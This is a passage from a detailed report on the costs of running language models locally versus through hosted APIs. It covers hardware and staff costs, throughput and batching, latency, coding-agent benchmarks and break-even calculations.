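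Parts also fail. Drives and fans are cheap to replace, but replacing an RTX 5090 that is out of warranty costs $6,599 at November prices. Large customers usually pay the supplier a yearly fee for repairs. Budgeting 5% of the purchase price per year is a reasonable starting point until the supplier gives a quote.

If the service runs on a single machine, it stops whenever that machine does. A second PC is an affordable backup. For a system with 64 accelerators in eight servers, a ninth server would cost about $300,000 at the estimated average price. The other servers could also keep the service running more slowly during a repair, if the staff have set up the software for that.

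### Staff time, upgrades and security

Pan gives the most detailed figures for the work involved:

| Work | Pan's figure |
| --- | --- |
| Initial set-up for many users | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Routine upkeep | 8 to 20 hours a month |
| Moving to a significant new model version | 1 to 3 engineering days |
| Total engineering time | 20% to 30% of a senior engineer, or $3,000 to $6,000 a month |
| Security or health-privacy audits | $15,000 to $25,000 a year |

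These are one blogger's estimates and are open to interpretation. Eight to 20 hours is only 5% to 12% of a working month, so the total of 20% to 30% must include upgrades, faults and other work. The figures also imply that an engineer costs roughly $95 to $125 an hour. Pan says an organisation without anyone experienced in running models should allow another three to six months for someone to learn.

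Much of the upkeep is keeping software versions compatible. A model runs on a serving program such as vLLM, which depends on Nvidia's programming tools, which depend on the card's driver. A new model may need a new version of vLLM, which may not work with the installed driver. Pan describes a financial company that moved its chatbot to its own infrastructure and had three outages caused by failures in this software layer. The serving program itself can also need replacing. Hugging Face stopped developing new features for its own serving program in December 2025 and told users to move to alternatives.

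A machine that more than one person can reach needs security work. Pan warns that, by default, the common serving programs don't check who is sending a request. A hospital that installs one on its network without adding a login system could let anyone on that network use the model, and perhaps overload it. Weight files in some older formats can also run hidden code when loaded, so staff should prefer the newer "safetensors" format and download from a source they trust. A security audit costs about the same for a small machine as for a large one, so it takes a larger share of a small project's budget.

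Disk space is a minor cost. At Pan's cloud prices of 8 to 12 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a copy of K3 costs $125 to $187 a month.

### The cost per year

All of this fits into one formula:

yearly cost = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ years of use + electricity + maintenance + wages

The table applies it to a PC with one RTX 5090 running a 30-billion-parameter model and to 64 accelerators running K3. Both machines last four years and then sell for 20% of their purchase price.

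| | One graphics card | 64 accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price | $8,500 | $2,400,000 |
| Resale value | $1,700 | $480,000 |
| Loss of value per year | $1,700 | $480,000 |
| Electricity and cooling per year | $310 | $137,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $425 | $120,000 |
| Wages per year | $9,600 | $400,000 |
| **Total per year** | **$12,035** | **$1,137,000** |

The inputs differ in quality:

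| Input | One graphics card | 64 accelerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price | Card: shop price of $6,599. Rest of the PC: $1,900, assumed | One commentator's estimate |
| Power | 0.7 kW for 2,000 working hours and 0.1 kW otherwise, assumed | 80 kW all year, calculated from an estimate for the cards and Nvidia's maximum ratings |
| Electricity price | $0.15 per kWh, assumed | $0.15 per kWh, assumed |
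| Cooling | None, assumed | 30% on top, assumed |
| Maintenance | 5% of the price, assumed | 5% of the price, assumed |
| Staff time | 8 hours a month, Pan's lowest estimate | Two full-time engineers, assumed |
| Cost of staff | $100 an hour, from Pan's range | $200,000 a year each, from Pan's range |
| Life and resale value | Assumed | Assumed |

The card's shop price is the only cost in the table that is an observed market price. None of the power figures was measured with a meter. A buyer can replace most of the assumptions in an afternoon by getting a supplier's quote, checking an electricity bill and looking up what engineers earn locally, but the resale value will stay uncertain. If card prices fall back to $1,999, nobody will pay much for a four-year-old one, and with no resale value the PC would cost $425 more per year.

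Wages make up 80% of the cost of the small machine, roughly in line with an analysis of 54 deployments, cited by Pan, in which staff accounted for 70% to 80% of the total. In the large case, wages are only 35% of the cost and hardware accounts for more. If the accelerators cost twice the estimate, the yearly total would rise by $600,000, or 53%, compared with 12% if electricity cost twice as much.

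The yearly cost of the small machine depends far more on staff hours than on the price of the card. At 20 hours a month instead of 8, the cost more than doubles, to about $26,400. For an enthusiast who spends one hour a month, it falls to about $3,600. The shortage has added $4,600 to the price of the card since its launch, which adds $1,150 a year in lost value and maintenance under the same assumptions. That is about 10% of the hospital's yearly cost and almost a third of the enthusiast's.

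The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of backups and audits. A spare PC, used only if the first one fails, adds about $2,260 a year, or 19%. A yearly audit at $20,000 would almost triple the cost of the small machine but add less than 2% to the cost of the large one. A hospital that replaced the graphics card with one of the 128 GB desktops would lose $700 to $1,580 a year to depreciation, while its wage bill would stay about the same.

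## Throughput and response time

On a machine with a fixed yearly cost, the cost per answer and the user's wait depend on how fast the model runs and how many people share the machine. Hosted and local models face the same physical limits, but a large host can usually work around them more easily.

### Prefill and decode

A model generates a response in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input and fills its KV cache. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token.

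Prefill is mostly limited by arithmetic. The model processes thousands of tokens together, so the GPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. In decode, the GPU has to fetch every active weight again for each new token. It does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

aistack's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from a benchmarking project at the Belgian chip research centre imec, puts numbers on this. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and read about 8 trillion bytes per second. It can therefore do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a job that needs fewer leaves part of the chip idle. Each parameter needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At 4 bits a parameter takes up half a byte, so decoding for one user needs only about 4 operations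 per byte.

Suppose a B200 runs a 32-billion-parameter dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) at 4 bits, so the weights take up 16 GB. Processing the 8,000-token patient file takes about 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 512 trillion operations, or 0.23 seconds at the chip's top speed. Writing a 500-token summary requires reading the 16 GB from memory 500 times, which takes one second at 2 milliseconds per read. The file has sixteen times as many tokens as the summary, yet writing the summary takes about four-fifths of the total time. This partly explains why vendors charge five times as much for output.

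### The speed limit for one user

Because decode depends on memory, a simple division gives the highest speed a single user can get:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second from memory, so with 16 GB of weights it can't produce more than 1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. In practice it produces fewer. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* reports an average of 52.1 tokens per second over ten runs on this card. The 27-billion-parameter model, stored at roughly 5 bits per weight, took up 20 GB of memory with its cache. If the card reads all 20 GB for each token, the maximum is 90 tokens per second, and the measured speed was 58% of that.

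Slower memory lowers the maximum generation speed in proportion. In *What's the best speed we can get with Qwen 3.6 27B*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one participant divided a memory speed of 270 GB per second by the model's size at 8 bits, 27 GB. The result, 10 tokens per second, was close to what another participant had measured. The 128 GB desktops in the previous section typically have similar memory speeds, so a large dense model will run slowly on them.

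Mixture-of-experts models suit these desktops better than dense models do. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits, the desktop reads 1.5 GB of weights for each token, so a memory bandwidth of 270 GB per second allows at most 180 tokens per second. The 27-billion-parameter dense model can reach at most 20 tokens per second at the same precision.

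The formula predicts speed poorly on the fastest machines. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, eight B200s can together read 64 TB per second, and the open-weight model GLM-5 needs about 21 GB of active weights per token. That gives a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second for one user, but real servers are far slower. A GPU runs many small programs for each token, and faster memory doesn't reduce the time it takes to start and synchronise them.

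Speculative decoding can partly overcome the ceiling. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full reading of the weights. Hugging Face's *Accelerating Qwen3.6 on Intel® Core™ Ultra Series 3 with DFlash* reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran more than 2 times as fast on a laptop chip for code, 1.6 times for mathematics and 1.3 times for chat. Code is probably easier to predict. The software handled only one request at a time, which is enough for a laptop but not for a shared server. Hessling hoped to reach 85 to 120 tokens per second with speculative decoding on the RTX 5090, but every method failed with the software available at the time.

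### Batching

Once a GPU has fetched a weight, it can use it for several users before it fetches the next one. This is batching, and it is the main reason a shared machine produces so much more text than a private one. Each user still has a separate KV cache, which the GPU must also read for every token. For one step, in which every user gets one token, the time is at least

(weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

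The table applies this to the RTX 5090 and the 16 GB model. Each user has loaded an 8,000-token patient file, which uses about 2.1 GB of cache at the rate calculated earlier for a model of this size.

| Users at once | GB read per step | Most tokens per second, each user | Most tokens per second, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.1 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 89 | 177 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 73 | 294 |
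| 6 | 28.6 | 63 | 376 |

Six doctors using the model at once get nearly four times as much text in total as one doctor would, but each gets it at a little under two-thirds of the speed. A seventh file wouldn't fit in the card's memory, so six is the limit here. Short questions need only small caches, so the limit comes from the chip's arithmetic speed instead. A B200 reaches that limit at about 280 users with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights it reaches the limit at about 70 users if it still does its arithmetic at 16 bits, because the weights take less time to read.

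Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a large host running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Under idealised assumptions, going from 100 users to 870 raises total output about sixfold and slows each user by about 30%. Beyond 870, the GPUs' arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the units are fully busy at about 130 users, which is one reason coding agents, with their long histories, are expensive to serve.

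Hosts can also use arithmetic units that sit idle while the memory is busy with one group's decode to start the next group's prefill. Epoch AI then fitted its performance model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a similar language model. In the fit, real systems reached about 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. These three adjustments cut the estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

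A hospital can buy the same GPUs as a hosting provider, but without the provider's customers in many time zones, it is unlikely to get hundreds of simultaneous requests at three in the morning.

### Cost per token

The cost of a token on any machine is

cost per token = hourly cost ÷ (3,600 × throughput × utilisation)

Throughput is the number of tokens per second at full load, and utilisation is the share of that capacity people use. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* uses this formula with utilisation at 100% and counts input and output tokens together. In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200*, a B200 produces 2,792 tokens per second while giving each user 50, at a cost of $0.17 per million tokens. That implies the GPU costs about $1.71 an hour. If it were busy only a fifth of the time, each million tokens would cost about $0.85.

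Low utilisation is normal for a machine that serves one organisation. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) cites averages of 15% to 22% for companies that run models for their own developers, and adds that even well-run systems rarely exceed 25% to 35%. Demand is near zero at night, climbs through the morning, dips at lunch and peaks again in the afternoon, but the company has to buy enough hardware for the peak.

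The small PC in the previous section costs $12,035 a year, or $1.37 an hour, mostly in wages. Hessling's card reached 58% of the ceiling with one user. If the small PC does the same with six, its full throughput is about 218 output tokens per second.

| Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | $1.75 |
| 20% | $8.75 |
| 5% | $35 |

At 5% utilisation, output from this mid-sized open-weight model costs nearly as much as output from Fable 5.2. Jobs that can wait until night, such as summarising archived files, lower the average cost of output because they add almost nothing to the yearly cost.

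Larger installations can have much lower costs. llm-d, an open-source project for running models across many GPUs, tested GLM-5.2 on 64 GPUs with traffic like that of coding agents. GPU rental cost $0.05 to $0.08 per million input tokens and $1.92 to $3.55 per million output tokens, compared with list prices of $1.40 and $4.40. The gap is much wider for input, probably because agents resend so much text that the machines have already processed. These figures exclude staff and all other costs of running a service.

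Hess (2026) reports in *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* that IBM and Red Hat ran a 753-billion-parameter open model for thousands of coding agents at a fifth to a tenth of the cost of commercial APIs. Both companies help develop llm-d, so they have an interest in presenting it favorably. A lower cost is still plausible because thousands of agents can keep the batches full, but a hospital with thirty users is unlikely to see the same saving.

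### The price of faster answers

A host can also trade cost for speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out the terms of this trade. For a single GPU with short inputs, the time per token is the larger of two terms:

time per token = max(*pN* ÷ *B*, 2*Nb* ÷ *C*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, *C* the operations per second and *b* the number of users in the batch. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. Dividing the result by *b* gives the GPU time per token.

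The two terms are equal at *b* = *pC* ÷ 2*B*, which is Erdil's best batch size. A smaller batch costs more per token without making anyone's answer faster, and a larger one slows everyone down without lowering the cost. (This is where the figure of 280 users on a B200 comes from.)

To go faster, the host can split the model over several GPUs so that each reads only part of the weights. But the GPUs must then combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as the group grows. With *G* GPUs at the best batch size, Erdil's equation becomes

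time per token = *L* × *r* × *t* × 2(√*G* − 1) + *pN* ÷ (*GB*)

*L* is the number of layers, *r* is the number of times per layer that the GPUs combine results (usually four), and *t* is the delay for one message between GPUs, about a millionth of a second. Adding GPUs shrinks the second term but increases the first, so beyond some number of GPUs, adding more makes the answers slower.

The table applies the equation to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits, with 80 layers, on H100 GPUs that read 3,350 GB per second.

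| GPUs | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per token, compared with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 47 | 1.01× |
| 8 | 156 | 1.2× |
| 26 | 236 | 2.6× |
| 64 | 195 | 7.9× |

Going from two GPUs to eight raises the cost per token by about 20% and more than triples the speed. Getting the last 50% of speed more than doubles the cost per token. For larger models, Erdil shows that the cost per token at top speed is about three times the minimum. Adding GPUs beyond that point raises the cost further and slows the answers.

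This simple version ignores long inputs and limits on how much data the GPUs can exchange, but it fits the market figures Erdil had. In 2024, the fastest host running on Nvidia GPUs offered this Llama model at about 150 tokens per second, close to the figure in the eight-GPU row.

Measurements from 2026 show the same trade on newer hardware. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — B300 vs H200*.

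| Speed for each user | B300: tokens per second per GPU | B300: cost per million | H200: tokens per second per GPU | H200: cost per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 tokens per second | 1,310 | $0.48 | 740 | $0.46 |
| 51 tokens per second | 1,085 | $0.58 | 563 | $0.60 |

Generating each user's answer 50% faster raises the cost per token by 21% on the B300 and 30% on the older H200. The H200 is slightly cheaper when users can accept slower text, so an organisation offered used H200s for overnight work has no strong reason to insist on the newer chip.

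### What a user waits for

A user's total wait has four parts:

wait = network + queue + prefill + (output tokens × time per token)

The first three, plus the time to produce one token, make up the time to first token. Epoch AI measured this for several hosted models from 2026 with hidden reasoning switched off. The table gives the times in seconds, calculated from curves that Epoch AI fitted to its measurements.

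| Model | 50,000 input tokens | 250,000 | 850,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 | 4.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 7.3 | 27.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |

An input of 50,000 tokens, about six patient files, delays the answer by only one to three seconds. The wait grows in proportion to the input for the Claude models and faster than that for the GPT models. Epoch AI thinks the two companies have made different design choices for long inputs. A new version can lengthen or shorten the wait. GPT-6.1 Sol took 77% longer than GPT-6 Sol to start answering at 50,000 tokens but was 13% quicker at 850,000.

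Output length usually matters much more. A model might answer one short prompt with a 150-token chat reply and another, which asks a hard question, with 10,000 tokens, most of them hidden reasoning.

| | Short reply, hosted | Short reply, RTX 5090 | Hard question, hosted | Hard question, RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 0.10 s | None | 0.10 s | None |
| Queue and prefill | 0.40 s | 0.17 s | 0.40 s | 0.17 s |
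| Output | 3.00 s | 2.88 s | 200 s | 192 s |
| **Total** | **3.50 s** | **3.05 s** | **200.5 s** | **192 s** |

The local figures are based on Hessling's median time to first token, 0.17 seconds, and a speed of 52.1 tokens per second. The hosted figures are based on an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second and a first token after 0.5 seconds, including 0.1 seconds for the network trip. That 0.5 seconds is roughly the value Epoch AI's line for Sonnet 5 would have for an empty prompt. Readers can replace these numbers with their own measurements.

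For the hard question, the network accounts for 0.05% of the wait. A vendor's fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, would save two minutes. A lower reasoning setting that halved the output would save 100 seconds and cost less. A desktop that produces 10 tokens per second would take nearly 17 minutes to answer.

The network delay recurs at every step of an agent's run, but the total is small. In the 20-step run from the billing section, a delay of 0.1 seconds per step adds two seconds, while generating the 10,000 output tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 200 seconds.

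### When the network trip matters

Network delay matters most clearly in voice conversations. People usually answer each other within a few tenths of a second and notice a longer pause at once, so a network trip of 0.1 seconds uses up a good part of the time available. SemiAnalysis gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, so the user hears any delay immediately.

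Delay is also a problem for autocomplete, because the user may type the next word before the suggestion arrives. At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token suggestion takes 0.2 seconds to generate, and a network trip of 0.1 seconds raises the wait after prefill to 0.3 seconds. A small model on the user's own computer is often the better choice, since these suggestions seldom need a very capable model.

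A local model also works without a network connection, which a hosted model requires. *Your AI can run on a plane* (Bart, 2026) describes people who run a coding agent on a laptop during a flight. Offline use matters more for an ambulance crew in a valley without a phone signal.

Running a model locally doesn't always keep requests off the internet. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) describes how the software company runs two open-weight models on a workstation with two GPUs. Its developers reach the models over a private network, and those working from home still send each request across the internet. Caktus chose this arrangement to keep its clients' code and data under its own control.

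### Slow periods and rate limits

An average response time hides the slowest responses. Epoch AI found that response times varied much more for Opus 5 than for Sonnet 5, and suspects that queues and routing inside the vendor's service cause a lot of the variation. At the typical interval between requests, Epoch AI's measurements of each model took less than ten minutes, so they can't show how much slower a hosted model gets during its busiest hours. To find that out, a customer has to time the model at different hours over a week or two.

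Vendors also limit how much each account can send, usually as a number of requests and tokens per minute. The service refuses requests above the limit, and the customer's software has to wait and try again. If a hospital's limit were 2 million input tokens per minute, it could submit 250 patient files of 8,000 tokens each minute. That is enough for daily work, but 10,000 archived files would take at least 40 minutes. All requests from an account count toward the same limit, so an overnight job still running at eight in the morning can block a doctor's request.

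A local machine has no such limit, but its capacity is much smaller. Akamai, a company that sells cloud services, warns that an overloaded server may keep accepting every request and reporting success while waits become far too long. Batching hides the overload at first, but then total output stops rising and the slowest answers get much slower. Akamai recommends limiting the length of requests and the number the model works on at once, and keeping the rest in a queue outside the serving program, where staff can see them and let urgent ones go first.

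Software configuration also makes a large difference. Fixstars, which sells this kind of tuning, tested a self-hosted GLM-5.1 with requests from real coding sessions. Before tuning, one request in ten took 59 seconds or more to return its first token. Afterwards that figure was 3.8 seconds on the same hardware, and the server could handle more than 50 sessions at once against a target of 30. Fixstars likely chose a favourable example to advertise its services, but the case shows that a slow local model may need better configuration before it needs more GPUs.

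Sometimes a program on the user's side causes the slowdown. aistack's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a follow-up to its July test, reports that a local model suddenly became much slower after an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. The server could reuse 97% of each prompt from its cache with a working version but only 30% with the faulty one, so it had to process about 27 times as much text from scratch. A date or a random number near the start of the prompt is enough to spoil the caching. With a hosted model, the main sign of the same fault would have been a much larger bill.

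A buyer can compare hosted and local models fairly by copying the method in Intility's *Beyond Intelligence*. Intility, which hosts GLM models itself, sent the same tasks to them and to models on Microsoft's Azure. It repeated each task, varied the number of simultaneous requests, and measured how long each answer took to start. Testing with one user at a time would not have shown how sharing a model among users affects response time.

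### imec's test of coding agents

In July 2026, imec's aistack team tested how these limits affect a software team. It gave 64 programming tasks to models on owned and rented GPUs and on commercial services. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. An agent has to read existing code, change it and run tests, so each task takes many steps.

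Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the commercial reference, solved 40 of the 64 tasks. GLM-5.2 also solved 40, but it needed a server with eight B200 GPUs. A smaller open-weight model on a single GPU solved about a third.

On 29 July, aistack added results for Kimi K3. K3 doesn't fit on eight B200s, so the team used eight B300s, which raised the hardware cost by about 20%. K3 solved 86.4% of the tasks, or about 55. aistack advises treating this score with caution because SWE-Bench Pro is public and its tasks may have been in K3's training data, but this wouldn't affect the speed results.

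| | Claude Opus 4.8, hosted | GLM-5.2 on eight B200s | Kimi K3 on eight B300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 62.5% | 62.5% | 86.4% |
| Parallel sessions | Not limited by own hardware | 24 | 16 |
| Total tokens per second with 16 users | | 170 | 122 |
| Median time per task | About 5 minutes | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Cost of all 64 tasks | About $98 | About 14 GPU-hours | About 20 GPU-hours |

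aistack describes K3 as roughly 8 times slower than its Claude Code baseline, and the five minutes in the table follow from that. By the same reckoning, GLM-5.2 was between five and six times slower. A developer who waits five minutes for a result may stay with the problem. After 38 minutes, most will have started something else.

With 16 users, GLM-5.2 produced about 11 tokens per second per user, far below the 50 in SemiAnalysis's benchmarks of the related GLM-5. The GLM-5.2 test used coding agents, which build up long histories and often stop to run a program or search the web, while SemiAnalysis used single requests with 8,000 tokens of input. A buyer who used a single-request benchmark to size a server for developers would greatly overestimate its performance.

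The GPU-hours in the table are a rough calculation that assumes 16 tasks always run at once. On that basis, GLM-5.2 costs the same as the Anthropic API if a B200 costs about $7 an hour, and K3 does if a B300 costs about $4.80. These break-even prices assume the server is never idle. At 20% utilisation, they fall to $1.40 and just under $1, and few buyers will get GPUs at those prices. K3's run costs about 75% more than GLM-5.2's, but K3 solves more tasks, so its cost per solved task is only about 27% higher if its score is genuine.

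aistack's own comparison of the hardware options found that owning a server costs about as much as renting one, once the price reflects the hours it really works. It concluded that a company should probably not buy GPUs to save money, though it may have other good reasons, such as data that can't leave the building or the wish to avoid rate limits.

Smaller models had already improved by September, when aistack gave the same 64 tasks to two newer ones. It tested each with three harnesses, the programs that let a model edit files and run tests and that control what text the model sees.

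| Model and hardware | Tasks solved | Average time per task | Total output tokens per second | GPU rental for all 64 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B on one H200 | 28 to 33 | 14 to 16 minutes | About 450 | $9 to $10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash on four H200s | 32 to 33 | 6 to 15 minutes | About 425 to 465 | $23 to $45 |

The times and speeds in this table come from aistack's totals. A model running on one GPU solved up to half of the tasks for about a tenth of what Anthropic's API had cost in July. That figure includes GPU rental only for the duration of the test, at $4.54 per H200 per hour, and a company that kept the GPU on all month would also pay for the nights. The comparison is also between a September model and a July price.

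The harness had little effect on the number of tasks solved but a large effect on the time. With OpenAI's Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash needed 192 million input tokens and finished all the tasks in an hour and a quarter. With Claude Code, it needed 480 million, took two and a half hours and solved one task fewer. Bart reports that Wouter Van den Bosch, who directs imec's AI products, said at a conference in November that the best combination can change within months. Van den Bosch advised companies to find out which departments use the most tokens and for what, then test alternatives on their own work.

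In some runs with the third harness, Pi, one or two agents got stuck repeating the same text until aistack's software stopped them after four hours. aistack left those runs out of its figures, so its averages don't reflect the problem. On a server with eight sessions, two stuck agents take up a quarter of them while other users wait, so a shared local machine needs a much shorter time limit.

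## When buying hardware pays for itself

A hosted bill grows with use, while an owned machine costs nearly the same every month however much work it does. The two costs meet at the break-even point:

break-even volume per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (hosted price per token − local running cost per token)

The hosted price is the average over input and output for the buyer's own mix of work. If the break-even volume is higher than what the machine can produce in a month, the machine can't pay for itself at any level of use.

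The PC with one graphics card from the hardware section costs $12,035 a year, or $1,003 a month. That includes electricity, so the local running cost in the formula is zero. Summarising a patient file on Sonnet 5.5 costs 2.1 cents, so the PC breaks even at about 47,800 files a month, or 406 million tokens. The card could handle that many. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports at least 319 output tokens per second from an RTX 5090 running the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. That is around 2,300 summaries an hour, or 400,000 in a month of working hours. The hospital is far more likely to have too few files to break even. If it moves 3,000 patients between wards each month, Anthropic charges it $63 for the summaries.

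For other buyers, the limit on the hardware's output matters more. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) considers an Nvidia A100 that rents for $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month if it runs continuously. The card breaks even at 3.7 billion tokens a month against a hosted price of 60 cents per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion against 15 cents. The paper puts the card's output at 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilisation, so on these figures it could never pay for itself at either price.

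But that output figure looks much too low. It equals about 157 tokens per second, while in the same tests each of 200 simultaneous users got at least 20 tokens per second. If all 200 requests ran at once, which is realistic only for short inputs, the card would produce about 7.4 billion tokens a month. At that volume, it would pay for itself against the 60-cent price but not the 15-cent price.

### The Carnegie Mellon calculation

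The best-known published answer comes from Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. (The staffing figures in the hardware section come from a separate blog post, also by a Pan.) They calculated how long it takes to recover the price of the GPUs for nine open-weight models, compared with five commercial ones. Their equations reduce to four lines:

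tokens per month = tokens per second × hours per month × 3,600

hosted bill = ⅓ × tokens × input price + ⅔ × tokens × output price

electricity = number of GPUs × kilowatts per GPU × hours per month × price per kilowatt-hour

payback in months = price of the GPUs ÷ (hosted bill − electricity)

In this cost model, an RTX 5090 costs $2,000 and draws 575 watts, an A100 costs $15,000 and draws 400 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The language models run at 8 bits per parameter.

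| Size | Model | Hardware | GPU cost | Tokens per second | Million tokens per month | Payback in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Kimi K2 | 16 A100 | $240,000 | 800 | 506.9 | 8.7–69.3 |
| Large | GLM-4.5 | 6 A100 | $90,000 | 400 | 253.4 | 6.5–51.5 |
| Large | Qwen3-235B | 4 A100 | $60,000 | 400 | 253.4 | 4.3–34.0 |
| Medium | gpt-oss-120b | 2 A100 | $30,000 | 220 | 139.4 | 3.9–30.9 |
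| Medium | GLM-4.5-Air | 2 A100 | $30,000 | 200 | 126.7 | 4.3–34.0 |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 1 A100 | $15,000 | 190 | 120.4 | 2.3–17.8 |
| Small | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 200 | 126.7 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Small | Qwen3-30B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 180 | 114.0 | 0.3–2.5 |
| Small | Magistral Small | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 150 | 95.0 | 0.4–3.0 |

Hardware for the small models pays for itself in 0.3 to 3 months, for the medium models in 2.3 to 34 months, and for the large models in 4.3 to 69.3 months. The shortest time in each range is in comparison with Claude 4 Opus, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The longest is in comparison with GPT-5, which cost $1.25 and $10.

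Readers can check the break-even time for Kimi K2 against GPT-5 by hand. Kimi K2's 16 GPUs produce 506.9 million tokens a month, which the second equation splits into 169.0 million input and 337.9 million output tokens. At GPT-5's prices those tokens cost $3,591, and 94% of that is for output. Electricity for the 16 GPUs costs $169, so the saving is $3,422 a month. Dividing the $240,000 hardware price by that saving gives about 70 months, close to the published 69.3.

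Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. Pan and colleagues define the working month as 160 hours (8 hours a day for 20 days), but their token volumes correspond to 176 hours. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same listed prices, so the equations should give the same payback time against either one, but the results for Kimi K2 are 69.3 and 63.1 months. The text describes 54 comparisons with six commercial models, while the results cover 45 with five. Llama 3.3 70B averages 28 points below GPT-5 on the benchmarks used, although models were supposed to come within 20% of the best commercial ones to qualify. These errors change individual results by a few months at most, while the assumptions behind the equations change them by years.

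### Idle hours and small customers

Running the 16 GPUs around the clock would shorten the payback period from 70 months to about 17. In a 730-hour month, they would produce 2.1 billion tokens, worth $14,892 at GPT-5's prices, and use $701 of electricity.

But Pan and colleagues also assume that the machine runs at full speed for every hour it is on. Payback time is inversely proportional to utilisation. At 20% utilisation during working hours, which is typical of the companies cited in the previous section, the payback time for Kimi K2 rises from 70 months to 350, or 29 years.

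The same assumption undermines their advice to small firms. They recommend the small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and give payback times of 0.3 to 3 months. Those times apply to a card that produces about 100 million tokens a month. Ten million tokens on GPT-5 cost $71, so a firm with that usage would need about 29 months to recover the cost of a $2,000 card. At the November 2026 price of $6,599, it would need 95 months. If an employee spent one hour a month on the machine, at $100 an hour, the firm would lose money.

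Pan and colleagues say large deployments start to make sense at 50 million tokens a month. At that volume, a hospital would pay $354 a month for GPT-5. If it bought GPUs to run Kimi K2 instead, it would take nearly 60 years to recover their cost.

Knoop and Holtmann avoid this mistake by putting actual daily use into their formula:

payback in days = hardware price ÷ (tokens per day × (hosted price − electricity cost per token))

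A $2,000 RTX 5090 pays for itself in 292 days against GPT-5 nano, a cheap hosted model, if the owner uses 30 million tokens a day. At 1 million a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. The paper behind these figures calls 30 million tokens a day moderate use for a small team, but that is over 3,500 patient files. The payback formula also leaves out staff costs. The saving of $6.84 a day, or about $208 a month, would pay for about two hours of an engineer's time.

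In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) criticises the assumption of full use and measures how much difference it makes. He sent requests with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens to rented H100 GPUs at seven different rates. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU at $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Compared with full load |
| --- | --- | --- |
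| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4× |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0× |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5× |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.2× |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.0× |

For the other models and formats he tested, the gap between one request per second and full load ranged from a factor of 17.5 to a factor of 36.3. At full load, half of the users waited more than 2.5 seconds for the first token, so a service that promised quick replies would have to limit itself to around 25 requests per second, at a slightly higher cost.

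Patil describes one request per second as nearly idle, but most organisations send far fewer. In the hospital example, the PC breaks even if it processes one patient file every 13 seconds of the working day. At 3,000 files a month, it would process one every three and a half minutes, which is too few to break even.

### The mix of input and output

The second equation is based on two output tokens for every input token, but few jobs have that ratio. The patient summary has 16 input tokens for each output token, and the 20-step agent run from the billing section has 58. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, uses a ratio of nine to one when he compares model prices.

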